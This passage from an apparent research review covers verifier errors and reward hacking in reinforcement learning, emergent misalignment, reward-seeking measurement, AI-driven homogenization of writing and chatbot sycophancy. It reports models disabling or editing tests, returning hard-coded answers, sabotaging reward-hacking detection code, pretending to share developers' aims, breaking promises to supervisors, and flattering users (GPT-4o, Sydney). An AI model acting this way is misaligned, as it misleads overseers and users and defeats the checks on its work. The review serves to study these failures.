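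The errors were also predictable from the starting model's behavior. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from that model and counted how many of the passing ones failed the extra tests. Tasks with higher counts tended to have more rewarded errors during training (rank correlation 0.80). For nine of the 11 persistent sources of error that Zhang examined, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the starting model's passing errors as among the trained model's.

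This is close to what an ideal filter would do, and it fits how GRPO gives every passing program in a group the same advantage. Results were similar in two other model families, where the share of errors stayed flat in one and fell in the other. However, the models were small, the wrong programs looked like ordinary mistakes that each suited a single task, and the experiment did not offer a trick that worked across tasks.

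Studies of random verifier errors also report little harm. Zhang reports that Plesner and colleagues (2026) found little loss from training with random errors in up to 15% of verdicts. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, with each error independent of the others. The average reward is then 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one. Training still favours correct answers, but by 0.8 instead of 1. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Rad and colleagues that such noise changes how long training takes but not its final outcome, as long as the difference in average reward stays positive.

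A test suite passes the same wrong program every time, so its errors do not average out as random errors do. Egashira and colleagues (2026) built systematic errors into an arithmetic verifier. The effect on performance ranged from a plateau to a collapse, depending on the pattern of errors rather than their overall rate. Tolerance of random errors therefore does not explain why Zhang's models were harmed so little.

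### Cheats that take over

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on tasks that could all be passed with the same trick. The models had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, and they could edit both the puzzle file and the test file. They could therefore pass by solving the puzzle, changing it or disabling the test. The training reward depended on the test and on basic formatting, while the researchers separately checked each answer against the original puzzle.

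When eight assistants went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and six got better at the puzzles. The team then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. These were all the solutions that had passed the test, which is how developers commonly select them, and about 1.2% had passed by cheating. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, however, several learned to cheat, some within 100 steps, and the worst reached a cheating rate of 96%. When the team removed the cheating examples and repeated both stages with that model, its cheating rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles.

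Cheats displaced correct solutions here, whereas an ideal filter would have kept cheats at their original share of the passing answers to each puzzle. Some models stopped using a skill they already had. The models copied the kind of cheat they saw in the examples. The model that cheated most almost always disabled the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done in the examples. A smaller model that had learned to cheat from the reward alone always changed the puzzle instead.

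With 2,000 examples, three small models began to cheat sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples were cheats than when 5% were. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model hardly cheated, even after SFT on solutions that included cheats. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzles with 10% cheating examples and also found that models trained only on outcomes quickly learned to exploit the test. Adding a learned reward for resembling the demonstrations kept cheating low and brought accuracy close to that of a model trained on the true score.

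A cheat can also spread without researchers planting it. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models for a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A model can label every example correctly without giving a rule by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again, since only a real rule would still work.

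The researchers trained two copies of Olmo 3 7B Think, starting from its DPO checkpoint. One earned rewards for correct labels, and the other only for answers that still worked after the renaming. In the first copy, the scores on both checks rose together for about 250 of the 500 steps. After that, the score on the training check kept rising while the score on the stricter check levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy showed almost no gap. Since the two runs differed only in the verifier, this is good evidence that the loophole caused the cheating.

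It is weaker evidence against the filter. If the model can't find a task's rule, a list may be the only answer that passes, and even an ideal filter would then lead the model to answer almost always with lists. The reported gap combines all tasks, so it does not show whether lists also replaced rules that the model could have found.

Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 of these tasks to released models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models never used a list, while GPT-5 nano used one 368 times. The researchers conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained on automatic checks. However, two Olmo 3 models with that training never used it, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The most informative comparison is between two 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3, which gave no lists, and Olmo 3.1, which had the same setup with longer outcome training and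 gave 13.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a failed attempt to train models to cheat. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole and trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on them. Across many variations of the training, the models learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for them. In one run, the gap between results on the flawed and secure checks grew five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent cheats were buggy attempts to solve the problem.

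EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of loophole and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find loopholes, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both exploited about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. A model that can find loopholes may therefore rarely use them unless asked. In that case reinforcement learning has little to amplify, as with the tricks that fool language-model judges.

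### Checks that leave out part of the task

A model can also score well by doing only the part of a task that the check covers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) studied this in a setting where software can calculate the true score of every answer. Access rules allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role. The model explains each decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so software can determine exactly which features mattered. The true score rewards explanations that cite those features and leave out the others.

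The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact score and several faulty versions of it. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table has two figures, they come from two runs.

| What the check rewarded | True score after training |
|---|---|
| The exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision, with no charge for extras | 0.667 and 0.639 |
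| Citing the relevant features, with no charge for extras | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.714 |
| The exact score, with each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| The exact score, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| The exact score under rules with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Features cited, as read by a language model | 0.865 |

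When extra features carried no penalty, the model padded its explanations. In one late example, it cited eight features when three had settled the decision. In one of these runs, the final model scored 0.940 on new cases according to the check, but its true score was 0.667. The check on the decision alone failed because the model soon stated the right decision in every sampled answer. All the rewards in a group were then equal, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

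Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these outcomes without training a model, by counting how often each check scored the worse of two explanations higher. The check that ignored reasons did this 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, and the check for sufficient features did it 21% of the time. Checks that overrated explanations encouraged padding, while checks that underrated them mostly slowed learning.

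In ten repeat runs with different settings, training on the check for sufficient features always produced a lower true score than exact training. The gap was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same problem in ordinary requests. Developers often add a condition to a request that software can check, such as including exactly five numbers, and reward answers that meet it. In five model settings, this training raised the average score for meeting these conditions from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, but average answer quality, as judged by a language model, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

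In three pairs of Olmo 3 checkpoints, outcome training also produced models that met more conditions but gave worse answers than the DPO checkpoints they came from. In the diversity measurements, the RL-Zero model trained on instruction following kept more of its base model's variety than the other RL-Zero models did, but given the checkpoint results, this does not show that it still answered the question.

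Yoon and colleagues partly corrected the problem by measuring how probable each answer was given only the request, without the condition. They gave a bonus to answers whose probability fell between those of two answers from the starting model, one written with the condition and one without it. Much more predictable answers got no bonus, because rewarding predictability without a limit had led to repeated phrases. With this change, the score for meeting conditions rose to 34.6 and average quality stayed at 4.6.

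### Why some cheats spread and others fade

Li and colleagues' account of shared weights holds that what happens to a cheat during training depends largely on how many prompts it works on. They tested this on a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, which is small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The experiment uses 64 multiplication problems with factors from 2 to 9, and each answer is one of the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. For each problem, the verifier accepts the correct product and one wrong string. The team varied how many problems shared the same wrong string while keeping the number of verifier errors constant.

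Before reinforcement learning, wrong strings made up 12.8% of the accepted answers on average. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong string. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong string, the share ended at 16.0% on average, and true accuracy was 84% instead of 97%.

The increase to 0.160 is not reliable. The ten runs ended anywhere from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of 0.11, slightly below the starting share. The share clearly grew with a larger step size (by 0.60) and with GRPO (by 0.66). Li and colleagues also gave each problem its own copy of the network, so that training on one problem could not affect another. The link between sharing and cheating then disappeared, which is strong evidence that the shared weights cause the link.

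In the simplest version of their theory, the other problems push a wrong answer up or down in proportion to

$$u-\bar V,$$

where $u$ is the share of problems that accept the wrong answer and $\bar V$ is the model's current pass rate. A cheat that works on 80% of problems gains probability while the model passes 60% of the time and loses it once the model passes 90%. A cheat that works on one problem in 64 is under downward pressure almost from the start. The full calculation also considers where the model already tends to give the wrong answer. Other effects are about as large, so the formula indicates a direction of pressure and does not forecast the outcome.

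This could reconcile the experiments on language models. Each of Zhang's errors suited one task, while disabling the test worked on every puzzle in *Countdown-Code*. EleutherAI's exploits also fit, since each kind worked only against its own verifier. The listing shortcut fits only if "the same wrong answer" can mean the same strategy, because the lists differ from task to task. Li and colleagues offer this reconciliation as a hypothesis and have not measured the relevant quantities in any of these models. Zhang's results do not fit it perfectly, because the share of errors mostly stayed level instead of falling.

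If the hypothesis holds, the benefit of repairing a test depends on which accepted errors developers remove, as well as how many. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors. Removing the wrong answer that all problems shared led to a true accuracy of 98.7%, while removing scattered errors led to 90.9%. With a larger step size, the difference grew to 38 percentage points.

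How common a cheat already is may matter as well. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, let $p$ be the chance that an answer passes and $q$ the share of passing answers that are hacks. For training with exact gradients and very small steps, they derive

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q}=p(1-p)\,(L+qD).$$

$D$ measures the difference between the weight changes that make hacks more likely and those that make correct answers more likely, and it is never negative. $L$ is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers, and negative if it favours correct answers over hacks. With invented values of $L=-0.2$ and $D=1$, a hacked share of 10% shrinks and a share of 30% grows. The same hack could therefore disappear in one model and become dominant in another that starts with more of it. $L$ and $D$ change during training,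 so early growth may not continue.

Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on monitoring. The prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients would follow exactly the same pattern whether every passing answer was correct or some were hacks, so more of the same data can't distinguish the two cases. A person reading the code can tell them apart only by knowing what the task required. The team's remedy therefore uses audits to check some of the accepted answers for correctness.

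### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Learning one cheat can lead a model to use others. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models trained on number puzzles a standard set of programming problems, with some tests visible and others hidden. In one 7-billion-parameter coding model, cheats made up 4% of the solutions that passed the visible tests before any training on the puzzles and 41% afterwards. On the puzzles the models had mostly disabled the test, but here they wrote programs that just returned the expected answers to the visible tests. A small language model identified the cheats, and its judgments agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

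MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report a much wider change in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, through synthetic documents or the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew it could exploit. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations where nobody had rewarded misbehavior. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

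The misconduct rose sharply when the model learned to cheat during training, which suggests that reading about cheating was not enough to cause the misconduct. Ordinary RLHF on chat prompts then made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations could have concluded that the problem was gone.

One remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the cheat. A model that earns rewards by cheating also learns to disregard what its developers want, unless the instruction makes cheating a way to comply. In the Anthropic experiment, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but misconduct elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

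Khalifa and colleagues tried a version of this on their most susceptible model, telling it to exploit the loophole during training and removing the instruction afterwards. Cheating nearly disappeared without the instruction, but the model solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered. Penalizing edits to the files, or removing cheats from the SFT examples, preserved its problem-solving better. Inoculation may also leave some misconduct in place. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report that after common remedies, a model can still misbehave when the prompt contains particular cues, so a test without those cues would miss it.

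Some rewarded errors probably do not have these effects. Zhang points out that the wrong programs in the MBPP experiment did not involve anything a model would recognize as cheating, and suggests that hacking may lead to other misconduct only when the model recognizes it as cheating. If so, two verifiers with the same error rate could have very different effects on a model's behaviour outside the training task, though Zhang's experiment did not test this.

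### Behaviour that depends on the grader

A narrow cheating habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, is reward-seeking only if it depends on the model's beliefs about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of reward-seeking from a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

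Such examples are easy to misread, because a model may suspect that a statement about the grader is part of a test. The full study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changes the model's beliefs through fine-tuning. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI wrote thousands of synthetic articles, memos and other documents about what various parties prefer. One copy of a model read that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy read the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies in how often they use a given style:

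$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader prefers the style})-R(\text{grader prefers the alternative}).$$

$R$ is the rate at which a copy uses the style. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The opposing preference matters because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. The documents describe preferences but never show a model acting on them, so the model can't just imitate the behaviour.

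To test the measure, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think it had learned its role less firmly than the others, but the result also shows that the measure is imperfect.

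They then applied it to four checkpoints from an o3 reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had merely learned more from the documents, those gaps should have grown too.

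The same method can test whether a model's honesty depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the work. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
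|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Fine-tuning on the documents about rewards for completion barely changed the late checkpoint's rate. This is consistent with the model already expecting its grader to reward completion, but the experiment does not establish it. Results were similar on a second task, in which the model could falsify reports. An honest answer from a model that acts on such expectations may show only that it expects the grader to reward honesty.

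Training a model to hack also increased the measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to alter the tests. On one choice of coding style, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 points to 86. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. The documents did not mention the cheats that either model had learned, so the increase suggests that the models had become more attentive to the grader in general.

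Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. They also had to adjust the documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in another model could mean either little reward-seeking or ineffective documents.

In the o3 run, outcome training increased the grader's influence relative to the user's, which is different from making the model more eager to please users. These effects are harder to tell apart after preference training, because the grader then often rewards what users like. The same method could separate them if one copy of a preference-trained chatbot learned that its grader rewards agreeing with users and another learned that its grader rewards correcting them. The second copy should become much less sycophantic if the chatbot flatters mainly to please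 its grader, but change little if it flatters out of habit.

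## Experiments with writers, raters and users

A model's repetitive answers don't necessarily make its users' work repetitive, because people choose among suggestions, edit them and add their own ideas. To learn how much a model's repetitiveness or flattery affects people, researchers have to measure what those people write, prefer and intend to do.

### Essays written with a base model

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with OpenAI's base model davinci (GPT-3) and one with text-davinci-003, a later, feedback-tuned InstructGPT model, in random order and on different topics. They collected 300 essays, ten per topic in each condition.

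When a writer pressed a key, the model offered five ways to continue the text. This suits a base model, because the task is only to continue a document. With both models, writers accepted suggestions about 70% of the time, and the model wrote roughly a third of the finished text.

Padmakumar and He had a language model summarize each essay as a list of key points, then measured how much the lists for the same topic overlapped. Their main measure, Rouge-L, runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

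| Measure | No help | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap with other essays on the topic | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Distinct key points, as a share of all key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word sequences, as a share of all | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with InstructGPT overlapped with one another significantly more than essays written with GPT-3 or without a model, and BertScore, which compares meaning using vectors, gave the same result. Ordinary significance tests probably overstate the certainty, because every essay on a topic is compared with the same few others and the overlap scores are therefore not independent. A permutation test on the key points avoids that problem, and it also distinguished InstructGPT from the other two conditions. GPT-3 did not differ significantly from writing alone, but on every measure in the table its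 result was a fifth to a third of the way from writing alone to InstructGPT, so the base model could still have a small effect.

The researchers used a keystroke record to separate the writers' words from the model's. The text people typed themselves was about equally varied in all three conditions. The extra similarity came from InstructGPT's text. Its five suggestions overlapped nearly twice as much as GPT-3's (0.20 against 0.11).

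InstructGPT models had undergone both SFT and preference training, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In the Olmo 3 measurements, SFT on other models' answers caused much of the narrowing.

### Better stories that resemble one another

Two well-known experiments from 2024 used chatbots that are now several generations old. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. Some worked alone, some could request one opening idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that any writer had been offered help.

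Access to one idea raised the novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. The gains went mostly to people who had scored low on a test of verbal creativity. With five ideas, their stories were rated 10.7% more novel and up to 26.6% better written. This put them about level with the stories of the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing from the ideas.

The assisted stories were also more alike. On a 100-point scale, similarity to the average story in the same condition rose by 0.87 points for writers offered one idea and by 0.72 for those offered up to five. These increases are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among unassisted stories. Offering more ideas did little to restore variety, perhaps because the ideas all came from the same model.

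Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, tested whether a chatbot makes each person's own ideas repetitive or leads different people to the same ideas. They analysed the work of 33 people, who thought of ways to improve a toy or puzzle and imagined the consequences of impossible events. Each person used ChatGPT 3.5 for half the tasks and Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with advice such as "Turn it upside down", for the other half.

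People produced about 15% more ideas with ChatGPT than with the cards, in 27% more categories. Each person's ideas were equally varied with either tool, but different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT, by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.47). Users can notice and avoid repeating their own ideas, but they can't see when ChatGPT has given other people the same ones. People also credited themselves with less of the work on their ideas, 48% with ChatGPT compared with 64% with the cards.

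Everyone who used the cards drew from the same small deck, so a shared source doesn't always produce similar ideas. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the cards leave the user more to work out, whereas ChatGPT's suggestions look finished. Every participant used a tool, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from ChatGPT making people's ideas more alike and how much from the cards making them more varied.

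Neither experiment included a base model, so they show how a finished chatbot affects a group of users but not which stage of training causes the effect.

### How large the effect is, and who does the planning

Later reviews also find that AI makes individuals' work more creative but reduces the diversity of ideas across people, though they disagree about how much diversity falls. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative than that of people working alone, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 61% of unassisted people. Their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse.

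That loss is more than twice the estimate from a review devoted to sameness. De Rooij and Biskjaer's *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies, and a shorter version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), estimates the effect at 0.33. The smaller figure is probably based on more evidence, because Holzner's 28 studies were divided among three questions. De Rooij and Biskjaer found stronger effects when the task limited which ideas were sensible, and some signs that the sameness persists after people stop using AI.

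How writers divide the work with AI also matters. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone one day and another with AI the next. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working with the AI. The paper came out in November 2026, but the students used ChatGPT 3.5, an older model.

| Who did what | Average similarity of stories |
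|---|---|
| Student alone, on the first day | 0.647 |
| Student planned the story, ChatGPT drafted and edited it | 0.710 |
| Student and ChatGPT worked together throughout | 0.743 |
| ChatGPT planned and wrote, student only approved or rejected | 0.779 |

Human raters also gave lower marks to stories that students could only approve or reject. The change in overall quality since the first day was 0.43 points worse for these stories, on a seven-point scale, than for stories written together throughout. The approve-or-reject stories mixed the most genres but were also the most alike, because ChatGPT steered different students towards the same mixture.

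When students did the planning themselves or shared it with ChatGPT, the genres they chose were no more uniform than when they worked alone. The similarity score still rose, perhaps because it also reflects prose style and ChatGPT had written much of the text. Comparisons with the unassisted stories from the first day are less reliable than those between the three randomly assigned groups, because every student wrote the unassisted story first.

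Changing the assistant may also help. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) argues for giving different users assistants with different characters. Such remedies need wider testing because existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users, as *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out.

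### The missing outcome-trained model

None of these experiments included a model trained only on outcomes, either as a writing partner or as an author whose work people judged. Holzner and colleagues list models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude, but no outcome-trained reasoning model. Base models are rare too. Wenger and Kenett also left them out when they studied how similar models' creative answers are, according to PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*.

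West and Potts's poetry contest comes closest to a blind comparison of the three regimes, but all its post-trained models had been through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so it didn't test outcome-only reinforcement learning on its own. Another language model was the only judge of stories by the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models.

Padmakumar and He's result suggests that, in such an experiment, an RL-Zero model that keeps most of its base model's variety should make people's essays only slightly more alike, if the similarity comes from the model's suggestions. It is harder to predict whether readers would like those essays, since nothing in the model's training rewarded good prose.

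The test would be fairly simple to run with the Olmo 3 checkpoints. Readers who didn't know the source would rate stories from each checkpoint for quality and originality, and the researchers would measure how much the stories differed. Each checkpoint must write several stories per prompt, because a reader who sees only one can't tell whether the model writes the same story every time.

### What approving answers do to users

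Experiments on sycophancy have studied advice about personal conflicts, which usually can't be checked against an answer key. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves as a person in a dispute from a Reddit forum, where the community had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the community. One of these experiments also varied the tone of the reply, and the other told some participants that a human had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat.

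The table gives the estimated effect of an approving reply compared with a disapproving one. Trust was rated from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
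| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, approval made people about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones.

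Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no difference to these judgements. People trusted a supposed AI less than a supposed human, but its approval swayed them just as much.

These effects come from a model's behaviour rather than its training method. In the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), both versions of the live chatbot used the same GPT-4o model. One had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had hidden instructions to treat them as the opposite. A base model or an outcome-trained model that approved as readily would presumably have similar effects.

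The experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues report that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval, so a neutral reply would have been hard to write. Without a neutral condition, the figures show only the difference between the effects of approval and disapproval, and criticism may have caused some of that difference by making people more doubtful and more willing to apologize.

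The problem is most serious in the live chat, where the critical version condemned people whether or not they deserved it, so its lower ratings could partly be a fair response to bad advice. The imagined disputes are better evidence that people prefer flattery to sound advice, because the disapproving replies matched the community's verdict and still got lower ratings. All three experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether anyone later apologized or went back to the chatbot.

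### How ratings can train the next model to flatter

Together, these preferences could create a feedback loop. A user who gets an approving answer becomes more confident of being right and rates the answer highly. The developer trains the next model on such ratings, so it approves more often. Satisfied users also return more often and give more high ratings to approving answers.

The live chat gives a rough idea of how strong this signal is. The confidence interval for the quality ratings implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen rating of the approving version would beat one of the disapproving version about 59% of the time. A reward model that learned this preference would score approval 0.37 higher. With a KL weight of 0.1, the exponential tilt would multiply the odds of an approving answer by about 40. This is only an illustration,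 because each participant rated just one version.

Users are unlikely to correct for the bias themselves. In the preprint, participants called the approving model objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. Wen's evaluators missed errors, but for the preprint's participants, approval seems to make the answer look better.

Cheng and colleagues measured participants' ratings and their wish to return, but not the effect of training a model on those ratings. They argue that such training has probably already made models more sycophantic. This is plausible, because the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 increased some kinds of sycophancy. But many developers use hired raters or other language models as judges, and these have no personal stake in the conflict. Cheng's participants were all in the user's position, so their ratings cannot be used to test Shapira's conjecture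 that feedback from users makes models more sycophantic than feedback from independent raters does.

Evidence about longer use is weaker. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* reports that students who see their AI tutor as sycophantic tend to depend on it more and feel less autonomous. The study is correlational, and dependent students may seek out agreeable tutors.

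Outcome-only training interrupts the feedback loop between users and the model because user ratings don't affect the reward. A developer could still restore the loop by choosing which version to release based on how many users return.

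## Sameness and flattery in chatbots in public use

Companies train the chatbots they release in several ways, and most keep the details secret. Measuring a finished chatbot therefore shows how common a behaviour is, but rarely what caused it. The cause is easier to find when a company changes a single model and users notice the difference, as happened with ChatGPT in April 2025.

### An update that users liked

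On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

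OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". According to the longer account, OpenAI trains its chatbots on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

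An example with invented numbers shows how much the weighting can matter. Suppose correcting the user scores 0.3 higher than agreeing on the main reward but 0.5 lower on the thumbs reward. Correcting scores 0.14 higher overall if the main reward has 80% of the weight, but 0.10 lower if the two rewards have equal weight. If a model starts out agreeing 30% of the time and the KL weight is 0.1, the exponential tilt would change that rate to 10% with the first weighting and 54% with the second.

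Besides adding the thumbs reward, the update changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. The episode fits Shapira's conjecture that training on users' ratings of their own conversations produces more sycophancy than training on independent raters' ratings. But neither account describes a version that differed only in the thumbs reward, so the effect of that reward can't be separated from the effects of the other changes.

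User approval also led OpenAI to release the update, a decision the company later called wrong. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. In Cheng's experiments, people rated approving advice more highly, which suggests that a short trial will tend to favour a flattering model. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials go well.

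### Bing's quarrelsome chatbot

Two years earlier, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became known for quarrelling with its users. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* collects screenshots of its outbursts. In the best-known conversation, the chatbot, internally named Sydney, urged the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife.

The conjecture that links each loss function to its own kind of misbehaviour assumes that Sydney was trained only to imitate, through pretraining and SFT, without reinforcement learning. A model that imitates human conversation can also imitate spite and jealousy. Raters usually mark down insults, so preference training should suppress them, but it may also teach the model to please. On this view, hostility results from too little pressure to win approval, and flattery from too much.

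The evidence that Sydney had no preference training is circumstantial. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, but that does not establish how the company had trained it. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI engineering for such models, described fine-tuning, simulated conversations and automatic classification of harmful ones, but did not mention a reward model. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot built on a version of GPT-4 that needed more training. Sydney also tended to repeat itself, as base models do.

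However, on 1 March 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive working on Bing, wrote that the chatbot's new modes used different fine-tuned and RLHF models. Some versions had therefore been trained with RLHF within weeks of the public launch. The launch version probably had little or no RLHF, but this can't be confirmed from the public record.

The launch version also had other problems that could have made it hostile. Parakhin explained that in long conversations the model lost track of who had said what, so it tended to continue an argument once one had started. A model that imitates text would be expected to do this, since a transcript of a quarrel usually continues as a quarrel. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. Bing also added search results to its prompts, and these soon included stories about Sydney's behaviour. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*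 raises another possibility, that such failures are harder to remove from larger models.

Training by imitation can produce a flattering or a hostile chatbot, depending on the examples and on the conversation so far. OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 by a form of imitation, and it agreed strongly with users in nostalgebraist's test. So even if Sydney learned only by imitation, its hostility would not be typical of that method. The screenshots also don't show how often Sydney was hostile, because people shared the strangest conversations.

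### How often chatbots take the user's side

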